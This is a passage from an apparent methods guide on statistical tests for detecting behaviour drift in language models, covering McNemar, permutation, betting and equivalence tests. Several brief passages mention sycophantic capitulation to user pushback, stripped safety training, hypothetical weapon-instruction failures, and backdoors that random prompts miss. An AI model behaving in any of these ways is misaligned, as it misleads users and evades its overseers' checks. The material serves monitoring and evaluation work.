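Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, calculate how much drift a small sample can miss. They compare versions of a model from different stages of training, using a judge that scores replies from 1 to 10. Suppose two versions give the same reply to a prompt in all 64 paired draws. The measured drift is zero, and ordinary confidence intervals run from zero to zero. But the versions could still differ in up to 5.6% of draws (1 − 0.025^(1/64)). Since two scores can be up to 9 points apart, the average drift on that prompt could be as large as 0.5 points. Lowering this limit to 0.05 points would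 take 663 paired draws, all with matching replies.

This is a worst case, because when replies differ, they rarely differ by the full 9 points. A tester with reason to expect smaller differences could justify a tighter limit, but not a limit of zero.

### Many replies to a few questions

A test with thousands of replies can still have a small sample. *From Prompts to Constructs (2025)*, a guide to using language models in psychology research, calls it an error to treat 1,000 replies from one model as 1,000 independent participants. Doing so makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

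*Overtrained, Not Misaligned (2026)* shows how much the choice of questions can affect the result. It compares models trained to write insecure code with models trained to write secure code, using eight questions unrelated to programming. The models trained on insecure code scored 32 points lower on alignment when asked for a wish and 30 points lower when asked what they would do as ruler of the world. On a question about boredom, the gap was under 3 points.

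The average gap across the eight questions is 12.9 points. If these questions were a random sample of possible questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 23 points, and collecting more replies to the same eight would hardly narrow it. A tester who had used only the four questions with the smallest gaps would have reported a drift of 4 points, and one who had used only the other four would have reported 21.

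Reports should state whether they are counting prompts or replies. Kaur's example is Anthropic's published safety information for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, with five replies sampled for each. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a confidence interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. The rate per reply, which is what matters to users, can't be calculated from the published figures, because each of the four prompts may have produced several harmful replies. Dividing the four prompts by all 1,640 replies would give a reassuring but incorrect 0.24%.

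### Effects that shrink on retesting

Small tests exaggerate the changes they detect. In the ten-reply test with a perfect baseline, an observed fall must be at least 50 points to be significant. If the true fall is 20 points, every significant result will overstate it by a factor of at least 2.5.

Statistically significant results exaggerate the true effect most when statistical power is lowest. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial (2026)* cites an example by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin of a study with 6% power. Significant results in such a study would overstate the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

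Choosing the largest of several effects has the same consequence. This may explain why Kaplan's self-interest scores fell by about 18 points in the preliminary run but only 12 on new questions. Kaplan expected the effect to shrink somewhat, but the preliminary estimate had an interval from 7 to 30 points, so chance could also explain the difference.

Other experiments also found smaller effects when the sample grew. *Detection != Reliable Control (2026)* describes attempts to make models more or less empathetic by altering their internal activity. One effect on judged empathy fell from 1.38 points to 0.62 when the sample grew from 8 to 50, and the new interval included zero. Another fell from 0.53 points to 0.40 when the sample grew from 15 to 50.

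Some effects disappear completely in a larger sample. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs (2026)* reports a 50-question pilot on whether a model abandons correct answers when a user pushes back. The model did so in 5 of 24 conversations with one style of pushback and in none of 72 with the other three, a difference with a p-value below 0.001. The difference had a plausible explanation, since that style included a request to double-check the answer. With four times as many questions, the same model abandoned its answer in only 9 of 636 conversations, and those 9 were spread over three styles. The original p-value was not adjusted for the other patterns that would have looked equally striking.

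Selection can also create apparent drift in a model that hasn't changed. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied public leaderboards, where the top model's score is likely to reflect luck as well as ability. They estimate that the winning scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. To check their correction for this bias, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

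When a developer tests several versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score, that score is likely to be too high. Suppose ten versions all refuse 90% of harmful requests, and the developer tests each with 200 different requests. The best score will be about 93% on average. If the developer uses that score as the baseline, an unchanged model will seem to have become worse when it is retested. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen version again and using only the new answers as its baseline.

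### Bayesian priors and their cost

A Bayesian analysis can give a usable answer when a significance test gives only "not significant". For the fall from ten acceptable replies to six, uniform priors on both rates give a 98% probability that the true rate has fallen.

The result depends on the prior, even when the prior is implicit. Bowyer and colleagues cite a proof that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors. Here those priors amount to adding one imaginary *unacceptable* reply to the baseline and one imaginary *acceptable* reply to the later sample. The probability that the rate has not fallen then rises from 1.8% to 4.3%, exactly Fisher's one-sided p-value.

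Uniform priors on two separate rates also assume that the rates differ at least slightly. A tester who thinks the update may have changed nothing should give that possibility its own probability. The ten-reply result is about four times as likely if the two rates were drawn separately as if they are identical. The probability of a change is now 80% for a tester who began with even odds and 31% for one who thought that only one update in ten changes this behaviour.

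An informative prior can make a small sample look much more precise, but using one in a stability test can amount to assuming that the system is stable. Suppose a tester summarises past results from the old system as 90 acceptable and 10 unacceptable replies, and uses this as the prior for the updated system. If six of ten new replies are acceptable, the estimated rate is 96/110, or 87%. This hides most of the apparent fall from 90% to 60%, because the tester has assumed that the new system resembles the old one. Past data are a reasonable guide to the old system's rate, but the tester needs a separate argument for applying them to the new one.

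Bowyer and colleagues recommend uniform priors because an informative prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias. They also simulated models that were mostly very good or very bad. A uniform prior describes such a group poorly, but the intervals it produced were still generally at least as reliable as the usual ones. If a tester uses an informative prior, that prior belongs in the locked baseline, and the report should also show the result under a uniform prior.

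### Good uses for a small test

Ten replies are enough to detect a very large change. If a system that never failed now gives acceptable replies only 20% of the time, the ten-reply test will detect the drop 99% of the time. The test is therefore a quick check for gross faults, such as a missing system prompt or the wrong model behind an interface.

A few replies per prompt can also be enough if there are many prompts. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) simulated audits of how many brands a model names when it recommends products. With one prompt, one model and five runs per condition, the power to detect a large effect was 15% to 19%, and reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs. With eight prompts and three models pooled, five runs of each gave 97% power to detect even a medium effect. These figures depend on assumed distributions of brand counts, so they are a rough guide for other behaviours.

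Small pilots help find ambiguous questions, unfinished replies and scores stuck at the top of the scale. They also provide a first estimate of the noise. But the drift measured in a pilot is a poor basis for choosing the size of the main test, because it may be exaggerated. If Kaplan's main experiment had been just large enough to detect an 18-point fall, it would have needed 2.25 times as many questions to detect the 12-point fall it found.

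A small number of trials can be strong evidence if each one separates safe from unsafe systems well. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, in which experts keep adapting their attacks to a model's replies. Suppose such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single unsuccessful campaign then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, a tester would need about 4,400 clean replies to shift the odds as far, if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. These rates are invented, and a tester would need a model known to be unsafe to measure the true value of the 90% rate. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

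One reply can prove that a system is capable of a severe failure. If an updated model gives working instructions for a weapon, no number of harmless replies can disprove that capability. But one reply does not show how often the failure occurs or whether the update caused it. Even one failure in ten replies after the update, against none in ten before, gives a p-value of 1. To find out, the tester can put the same prompt to the old and new versions 100 times each. The tester should leave the original failure out of the count, because it was the reason for choosing the prompt.

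## Testing whether behaviour has changed

The right statistical test depends mainly on the kind of score and how often the tester looks at the results. A test that works well for a single comparison will raise far too many false alarms if the tester repeats it every week.

### Yes-or-no scores on the same prompts

When both versions of a system answer the same prompts, most prompts get the same score before and after. The rest are called flips, and if the overall rate hasn't changed, they are equally likely to go in either direction. Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to check whether a cheaper way of running a model has made its answers worse.

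Suppose a system refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests before an update and 170 after it. Fifteen prompts flipped from refusal to compliance and five flipped the other way. Twenty coin tosses can come out in 1,048,576 ways (2²⁰), and 21,700 of those have 15 or more heads:

21,700/1,048,576 = 0.021

If the update had made no difference, a split at least this bad would occur about 2% of the time. A tester who ignored the pairing would divide the same 5-point fall by a standard error of 3.3 points and get a p-value of 0.065, which is not significant.

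Both p-values are one-sided, because they include only results at least this far towards fewer refusals. The two-sided McNemar value is twice as large, 0.041. A one-sided test is reasonable when only one direction would be a problem, but that direction has to be specified in the locked baseline. The problem is fewer refusals for harmful requests and more refusals for harmless ones.

Prompts that did not flip do not affect the p-value. Fifteen flips in one direction and five in the other give a p-value of 0.021 whether the test had 200 prompts or 20,000, although the drift is 5 percentage points in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The tester should therefore report the drift and its confidence interval as well as the p-value.

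### How small a fall the test can detect

For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the minimum detectable drift is approximately:

2.5 × √(share of prompts that flip/number of prompts)

With 200 prompts, of which 10% flip, this is 5.6 points.

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to Llama and Mistral models from 2024 and 2025, using up to 25,282 benchmark questions. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The "cache" holds intermediate results for the text a model has already processed.

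| Model and change | Questions that flipped | Change in accuracy | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same setup run again | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| 8B, older processors | 2.7% | +0.14 points | 0.92 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights and calculations | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit cache | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 points | below 0.00001 |
| 70B, 8-bit cache | 4.2% | −0.29 points | 0.025 |

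The first two rows are null tests, since neither change should affect the model's ability, and the test correctly found no fall in either. Kübler and colleagues claim that their method can detect a fall of 0.3%, based on the last row, where 453 answers flipped for the worse and 395 for the better among 20,282 questions.

That result is weaker than the others. Kübler and colleagues also combined the separate benchmarks in two other ways, which gave p-values of 0.046 and 0.076. They treated a model as worse if any of the three p-values was below 0.05, a rule that they calculate could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time. Keeping the false alarm rate to 5% would require a p-value below 0.017, and none of the three was that low for the 0.29-point fall. By the formula above, the test would also miss a true fall of 0.3 points about one time in three. The evidence for the 0.79-point fall is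 much stronger, and few people would have noticed that fall in a list of accuracy figures.

Kübler and colleagues recommend removing prompts that never flip, because running them costs money and does not help to detect a fall. The team ran the original 8B model ten times on 12,032 questions at a temperature of 0.3 and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Dropping those questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache.

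Removing stable prompts is riskier in a safety test. The requests that a model refuses every time are often the most dangerous, and a tester who removes them will miss an update that makes the model comply. Removing stable prompts also makes the measured drift larger than it would be over the full set.

### Can flips alone show that a model is worse?

Kübler and colleagues were partly responding to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which compared compressed versions of Llama 2 and Yi with the originals. Both model families are now several generations old. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

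The many flips between right and wrong answers nearly cancel, even though a multiple-choice question has more wrong options than right ones. Dutta and colleagues explain that a model tends to be less sure of its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. With one kind of 4-bit compression, Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of its correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones, and some of the changed incorrect answers became correct.

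Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model is meant to replace the original without users noticing, so a tester should measure its distance from the original as well as its accuracy. They propose the flip rate as a simple measure of this distance. In conversations scored by GPT-4, compressed models with many flips did noticeably worse than the originals, despite similar benchmark accuracy.

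Kübler and colleagues object that unchanged models flip answers too. In their experiments, the flip rate also failed to separate versions that had lost accuracy from those that hadn't. Two 8-bit versions of the 8B model had almost the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had lost accuracy. A rule rejecting any model with more than 5% flips would have rejected both. On the 70B model, the same rule would have passed a version with 4.2% flips whose accuracy had fallen by 0.61 points, a highly significant drop.

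These results show that a flip rate cannot establish that a model has become *worse*, but they don't show that flips are harmless. The 8-bit version lost no accuracy yet flipped at least three times as many answers as any of the null tests, so its answers to individual questions really had changed. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a later study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that isolates the flips caused by a perturbation by subtracting those that restarts, batch changes and different serving software produce. This would leave about 6 percentage points of the 8-bit version's 8.7% flip rate.

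Flips that cancel out in the refusal rate can still matter a lot in a safety test. If ten requests flip from refusal to compliance and ten flip the other way, the refusal rate stays the same and the one-sided McNemar p-value is 0.59. But if the new failures include instructions for a weapon and the new refusals concern rude jokes, the system has become more dangerous. The tester should read the responses that flipped and score severe requests separately if they matter more.

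A tester who can see token probabilities can also estimate how often the most probable token has changed. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was close to the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two versions' token probabilities (median ratio 1.05). This estimate measures faithfulness to the original model, and Almeida Felicio cautions that a more faithful copy is not always more accurate.

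### Graded scores and several answers per prompt

McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no score per prompt from each version. If a tester ran each of the 200 prompts ten times per version and counted every run separately, even though each version repeated its answers exactly, the 15 and 5 flips would become 150 and 50, and the p-value would wrongly fall below one in a billion.

Kübler and colleagues instead average the scores for each prompt and then use a *permutation test*:

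1. Subtract each prompt's average score after the change from its average before, and take the mean of these differences.
2. Reverse the sign of each difference with probability one half, as though "before" and "after" had been swapped for that prompt, and calculate the mean again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 10,000.
4. Count how many of the shuffled means are at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (count + 1)/(repetitions + 1).

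The same procedure works for ratings from 1 to 7. When the test contains several wordings of each question, the tester should reverse the signs for a whole question at once, because its wordings tend to drift together.

Converting graded scores to yes or no discards information. In one experiment with 8-bit weights, the average score for matching a correct answer fell from 59.2% to 58.2%. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0014 on the original scores, and 0.047 when every score above 50% was counted as a pass and the rest as failures.

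### Comparing whole answers

A tester who doesn't know which behaviour might have changed can compare the text of the two versions' answers. The null hypothesis is that both versions produce the same distribution of answers to each prompt, which is much stricter than having the same refusal rate.

The test takes several answers to each prompt from each version and calculates a distance between the two groups. It then shuffles the "before" and "after" labels among the answers to each prompt and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If nothing has changed, the labels are arbitrary and the real distance should be typical of the shuffled ones. The p-value comes from the same count as in step 4 above.

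This method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs enough answers. With one prompt and three answers from each version, there are only 20 ways to divide the six answers into two groups. Swapping the groups usually leaves the distance unchanged, in which case the p-value cannot be below 2/20, or 0.10.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a distance based on matching positions. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token, and the distance between the groups is:

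average similarity within "before" + average similarity within "after" − 2 × average similarity between them

Each version of five Llama and Mistral models continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, ten times per fragment. With these 250 continuations per version, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantization or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text). It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after one pass through the data, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text.

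Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A service failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, because the researchers considered either acceptable. The findings don't show what the same companies serve today, but the method still applies.

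Rauba and colleagues measure similarity with embeddings, so their test responds more to differences in meaning than in wording. Measures based on overlapping words proved less reliable and highly sensitive to small changes. To calculate the p-value, Rauba and colleagues shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores, because one unusual answer affects every score that involves it. The scores are therefore not independent, and shuffling them would give a wrong p-value.

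*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous monitoring system that uses only the first token of each answer. Each check sends 800 short requests, converts the first tokens into embeddings and compares them with a baseline set. In trials on small models that the researchers ran themselves, the system detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the next check. It took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The trials produced no false alarms.

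The system also monitored commercial services. In November 2025, it reported a change at nearly every check of one company's version of the Kimi K2 model, but none for the version served by Moonshot, the model's developer. In December, it reported a change at another company, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a failure.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cut the cost about 30-fold by searching for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable. Even a slight change to the model then alters which one appears. Leshin and colleagues point out that the tester has to find such prompts separately for each service and may have to find new ones after every change.

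### Harmless changes also count as changes

A significant result from any of these tests means that the answers differ, but the difference may be trivial. Suppose a system used to refuse harmful requests with "I can't help with that" and now begins with "Sorry, I can't help with that". The refusal rate is 100% both times. But the extra word shifts every later word by one position, so a position-by-position comparison finds almost no matches. The first-token test would also report a change. An embedding test would probably find a smaller difference, since the meaning is nearly the same.

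Even a large distance may reveal little about quality. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the distance between two services accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on programming problems differed (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart because both services gave wrong answers of different kinds.

Distribution tests can also miss changes that matter. A test of first tokens can miss an update that makes answers more harmful but leaves their openings unchanged, and a test with 25 prompts can miss a change that affects only one kind of request. Distribution tests are therefore best for deciding when to run a fuller evaluation. They can serve as the final test when the claim is that nothing has changed, for example when a company promises to serve a particular set of published weights.

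### How false alarms accumulate

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. If a tester checks an unchanged system with ten independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If twelve independent behaviours are each tested once at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% when nothing has changed. The chance is usually lower for related scores, such as two measures of politeness for the same replies, because their false alarms tend to occur together.

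Testing one growing sample repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. A tester who plans to collect 1,000 answers, calculates a p-value after every 100 and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05 has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. This is lower than the 40% for ten independent tests because each test reuses the earlier answers, but it keeps rising as the tester continues. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is eventually certain.

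Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms, using simulated monitoring data in which nothing changed. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated on the most recent scores whenever a new one arrived, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. When Li introduced a change partway through, 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset raised an alarm before the change.

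### Correcting for several behaviours

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twelve behaviours, a change in any one of them counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The probability of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the false-alarm probabilities of the individual tests, so it stays at or below 5% even if the scores are related.

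Correcting for the number of behaviours tested lowers the test's power. If a behaviour has 20 flips, at least 15 must be for the worse to count as drift when it is the only behaviour tested, and at least 17 when it is one of twelve. With twelve behaviours, keeping 80% power to detect the same drift takes nearly twice as many prompts.

*Holm's method* gives the same protection as Bonferroni and is never less powerful. With 12 tests, the tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. If the three smallest values are 0.003, 0.0044 and 0.02, the first two count as changes under Holm's method, but only the first does under Bonferroni. Almeida Felicio used Holm's method to test whether any of nine ways of altering a model departed from the general pattern. Only the removal of whole layers still did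 after the correction.

The role-playing experiments by Rauba and colleagues show how much correcting for multiple comparisons can matter. They tested eight roles on nine models, most of them now old, and 18 of the 72 p-values were below 0.05. Chance alone would produce three or four, so some of the effects are probably real. But a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0007, and only two were below 0.001, so at most two results would remain significant. Rauba and colleagues explain the correction, but their table marks significance by the uncorrected thresholds.

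A tester who mainly cares about one behaviour can mostly avoid this drawback by naming that behaviour in the locked baseline and testing it at the full 5% significance level. A surprising result on any other behaviour is then a reason to run a new test.

Sometimes the question is whether *anything* in a set of benchmarks has become worse. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways to answer it:

- **Pooling** puts all the flips together and runs one McNemar test. It has the most power when the fall is spread across all the benchmarks.
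- **The largest drop** uses the benchmark with the most lopsided flips and simulates how lopsided the worst one would look by chance. It works best when only one benchmark is affected.
- **Fisher's method**, which is different from Fisher's exact test, combines the separate p-values. Two independent benchmarks with p-values of 0.08 give a combined value of 0.039. Its power is between those of the other two.

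In their results for an 8B model with 8-bit weights, pooling gave 577 flips for the worse and 549 for the better, with a p-value of 0.21. But on a set of difficult science questions, 17 flips were for the worse and only 4 for the better, and the other two methods both gave a p-value of about 0.01. Fisher's method assumes independent tests, so it is unsuitable for combining several scores of the same replies.

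### Betting against an unchanged system

All these corrections require the tester to know the number of tests in advance. A regulator who checks a service every week for an unknown number of years needs a test that allows unlimited checks. Richter and colleagues provide one by treating evidence as winnings in a betting game.

An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that the system has changed. For each prompt, both versions answer and a scorer rates the two answers. The bettor's wealth then changes as follows:

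new wealth = old wealth × [1 + φ(score before) − φ(score after)]

The bet is a function φ that assigns each possible score a number between −½ and ½. The bettor has to choose φ before seeing the next pair of scores. If the system is unchanged, the two scores have the same distribution, so the φ terms cancel on average and the average multiplier is exactly 1. No choice of φ is then profitable in the long run. If the system has changed, a good choice of φ makes the bettor's wealth grow.

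For yes-or-no scores, a simple bet sets φ to ¼ for an acceptable answer and −¼ for an unacceptable one. The wealth is multiplied by 1.5 when the answer to a prompt changes from acceptable to unacceptable, halves when it changes the other way, and otherwise stays the same. The tester reports a change as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated false-alarm rate, so the threshold is $20 for a 5% rate.

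Applied to the earlier example of 15 flips for the worse and 5 for the better, the bet gives:

1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵ = $13.70

This is not enough for an alarm, although McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.021. No fixed bet of this kind would have done better on these flips. The test is less sensitive at any single point because it allows the tester to look after every prompt. The tester can also continue, and one more flip for the worse would bring the wealth to $20.50. If the first eight flips had all been for the worse, the wealth would have reached $25.60 and the test would have ended there.

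To prove the false-alarm guarantee, suppose the system is unchanged and the bettor stops on reaching $20. Because the game is fair, the bettor's average final wealth cannot be more than the initial $1. If the bettor reaches $20 with probability *p*, those cases alone contribute 20*p* to the average, so 20*p* ≤ 1 and *p* is at most 5%. The general result is called Ville's inequality.

This argument holds no matter when or why the tester stops looking. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to watermarks, gives the example of giving up when the wealth falls below 0.1. However, stopping without an alarm does not prove stability, just as a large p-value does not.

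The guarantee holds only if every bet is fair. If the tester sends the same prompts every week and compares the answers with one stored baseline set, any chance variation in that set affects every comparison, and the wealth can grow even though nothing has changed. Richter and colleagues avoid this by using new prompts each time and collecting answers from both versions.

They also replace the simple bet with a small neural network that learns φ from the scores collected so far. The network can detect changes that leave the average the same, such as when scores that used to cluster in the middle now fall at both extremes. An optional tolerance makes every multiplier slightly smaller, so the wealth grows only if the change is larger than the tester is willing to accept.

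### What the betting test detected

Richter and colleagues tried the method on three models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B), so their findings about the models themselves are dated. They removed each model's safety training in stages and saved ten versions along the way. Each version continued prompts that tend to elicit toxic language, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity.

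With at most 2,000 prompts, the test detected the change in nearly 80% of cases even for the Llama versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. Results for the other two models were similar. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. They repeated this check only 24 times per model, so the proof is stronger evidence for the guarantee than the check.

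The test also detected side effects of harmless-looking training. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of Llama, each on a different group of ordinary language tasks. With a strict tolerance and up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected a change in toxicity in every run. The most toxic version, trained to describe computer code, recognise stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a Llama model that other developers had deliberately trained to refuse less.

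Random prompts are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, and Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to find one. Their test also depends on a stable scorer. To check the scorer, Li runs a second betting test on 200 fixed answers that people have already rated. Since those answers never change, only a change in the AI judge can move their scores. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the second test identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 runs on another, raising no alarm in the other ten. Its false-alarm rate was about 3% on the same data on which the ordinary repeated test had failed.

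Betting tests can also cover several behaviours at once if the tester raises the threshold. With twelve behaviours, the wealth on any one of them has to reach 12/0.05, or $240.

### Matching the test to the question

| Kind of score | Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, same prompts, one answer each | Has the rate fallen? | Exact one-sided McNemar test |
| Yes or no, different prompts | Has the rate changed? | Fisher's exact test for small samples, or the standard error of the difference for large ones |
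| Yes or no, same prompts | Have individual answers changed, even if the rate has not? | Flip rate compared with the flip rate in null tests |
| Ratings, or several answers per prompt | Has the average changed? | Permutation test that reverses the sign of each prompt's difference |
| Whole texts | Is anything about the answers different? | Permutation test on a text or embedding distance |
| Several behaviours | Which of them have changed? | The appropriate test for each, with Holm's method |
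| Scores that keep arriving | Has behaviour changed yet? | Betting test |

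## Setting the tolerance band and testing for equivalence

McNemar's test, the betting test and the other methods in the previous section are designed to detect changes in behaviour. To call a system stable, the tester needs evidence that any change is smaller than a stated size. An equivalence test can provide that evidence, but the tester has to choose the tolerance band first, and that choice often determines the result.

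### Why "no significant difference" does not show stability

If "no significant difference" counts as a pass, a weaker test passes more systems. Suppose an update cuts a system's refusal rate for harmful requests from 90% to 80%. The table shows roughly how often a tester would pass that system and how often they would pass an unchanged one, assuming independent samples before and after the update. The equivalence test has a band of ±5 points.

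| Replies per version | "No significant difference", after a 10-point fall | "No significant difference", no change | Equivalence test, after a 10-point fall | Equivalence test, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 95% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 100 | 48% | 95% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 400 | 2% | 95% | under 1% | 52% |
| 800 | under 1% | 95% | under 1% | 91% |

With 50 replies per version, the significance test passes the damaged system 71% of the time. The equivalence test rarely passes any system, even an unchanged one, because 50 replies are too few to show that drift is below 5 points.

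Published claims seldom meet the stricter standard. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None gave a numerical margin set in advance. Singh says that the claims can't be checked against a standard the claimant had set, not that any of them are false.

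### Two one-sided tests

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, and statisticians call it TOST for short. With a band of ±5 points, the tester:

1. assumes that the score has fallen by 5 points or more, and tests whether the data rule this out at the 5% level;
2. assumes that the score has risen by 5 points or more, and tests whether the data rule this out at the 5% level;
3. concludes that the drift is inside the band only if the data rule out both.

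This reverses the burden of proof, since the tester starts by assuming unacceptable drift. The probability of false reassurance, which means passing a system whose drift is outside the band, is now at most 5%. Running two tests requires no correction, because the true drift can't be beyond both edges at once, so only one of the tests can wrongly reject.

A simpler way to get the same answer is to calculate a 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the measured drift, and check whether all of it lies inside the band. A 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, which matches the two 5% tests. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a 95% interval instead, which lowers the risk of false reassurance to 2.5% but takes more data. The locked baseline should specify which interval to use.

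### The same fall with 200 prompts and with 1,000

Suppose the refusal rate falls by 3 points, 10% of prompts flip, and the tolerance band is ±5 points. With 200 prompts, 13 flip from refusal to compliance and 7 flip the other way, and the standard error of the paired drift is √((0.10 − 0.03²)/200), or 2.2 points. With 1,000 prompts, the corresponding counts are 65 and 35, and the standard error is 1.0 point.

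| | 200 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Measured drift | −3 points | −3 points |
| 95% interval (has behaviour changed?) | −7.4 to +1.4 | −4.95 to −1.05 |
| 90% interval (is drift inside the band?) | −6.7 to +0.7 | −4.6 to −1.4 |
| Conclusion | Inconclusive | Changed, but within tolerance |

Only the larger test supports a verdict, which is that behaviour has changed and that the change is acceptable under this band.

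*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports this combination in a study of six models and 60,112 scored answers. Gringras compared direct questions with questions put through scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. Two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant but within the ±2-point band Gringras had registered beforehand. A third scaffold, which splits a question into parts for separate model calls, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

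An average change inside the band can still include large changes in individual models. On questions that test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the question-splitting scaffold lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Those changes average to a 1-point rise, which is inside the ±2 band. A claim that one model is stable therefore needs a separate equivalence test on that model's scores for each behaviour.

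### How many prompts an equivalence test needs

If the system has not changed, an 80% chance of passing requires:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × variance/band²

The variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*) for independent samples. For paired yes-or-no scores, it is the share of prompts that flip. The 1.28 comes from splitting the 20% of misses equally between the two edges of the band, since sampling error in either direction can push the interval out. Each edge gets 10%, which is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than 1.28 standard errors above the mean.

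| Tolerance band | Independent replies per version, 90% refusal rate | Paired prompts, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 155 | 86 |
| ±5 points | 617 | 343 |
| ±3 points | 1,713 | 952 |
| ±1 point | about 15,400 | about 8,600 |

These figures assume no true drift. If the true refusal rate has fallen by 3 points, the drift is only 2 points from the edge of a ±5-point band, and a paired test with 10% flips needs about 1,530 prompts. The 1,000-prompt test above passed, but it had only a 64% chance of doing so if the true drift was this large. The number of prompts needed rises without limit as the true drift approaches the edge of the band.

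Singh publishes similar tables for compressed models, based on how often their answers actually flip. At ±2 points, testing a typical compressed model takes 2,164 questions on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and 749 on GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. GPQA needs fewer because only 4.8% of its answers typically flip, compared with 14.0% on MMLU. However, Singh's formula uses 0.84 where it should use 1.28, so an unchanged system has a 60% chance of passing, not the stated 80%. The corrected figures are about 3,000 questions for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA.

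Testing several behaviours makes it harder for a stable system to pass. If the claim is that all twelve behaviours are inside their bands, every test has to pass, so the risk of false reassurance stays at 5% without any correction. But if the tests are independent and an unchanged system has an 80% chance of passing each one, it will pass all twelve only 7% of the time (0.8¹²). To restore the overall chance to 80%, each test needs about 98% power, which raises the required sample from 617 replies per version to about 1,150.

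### Basing the band on harm

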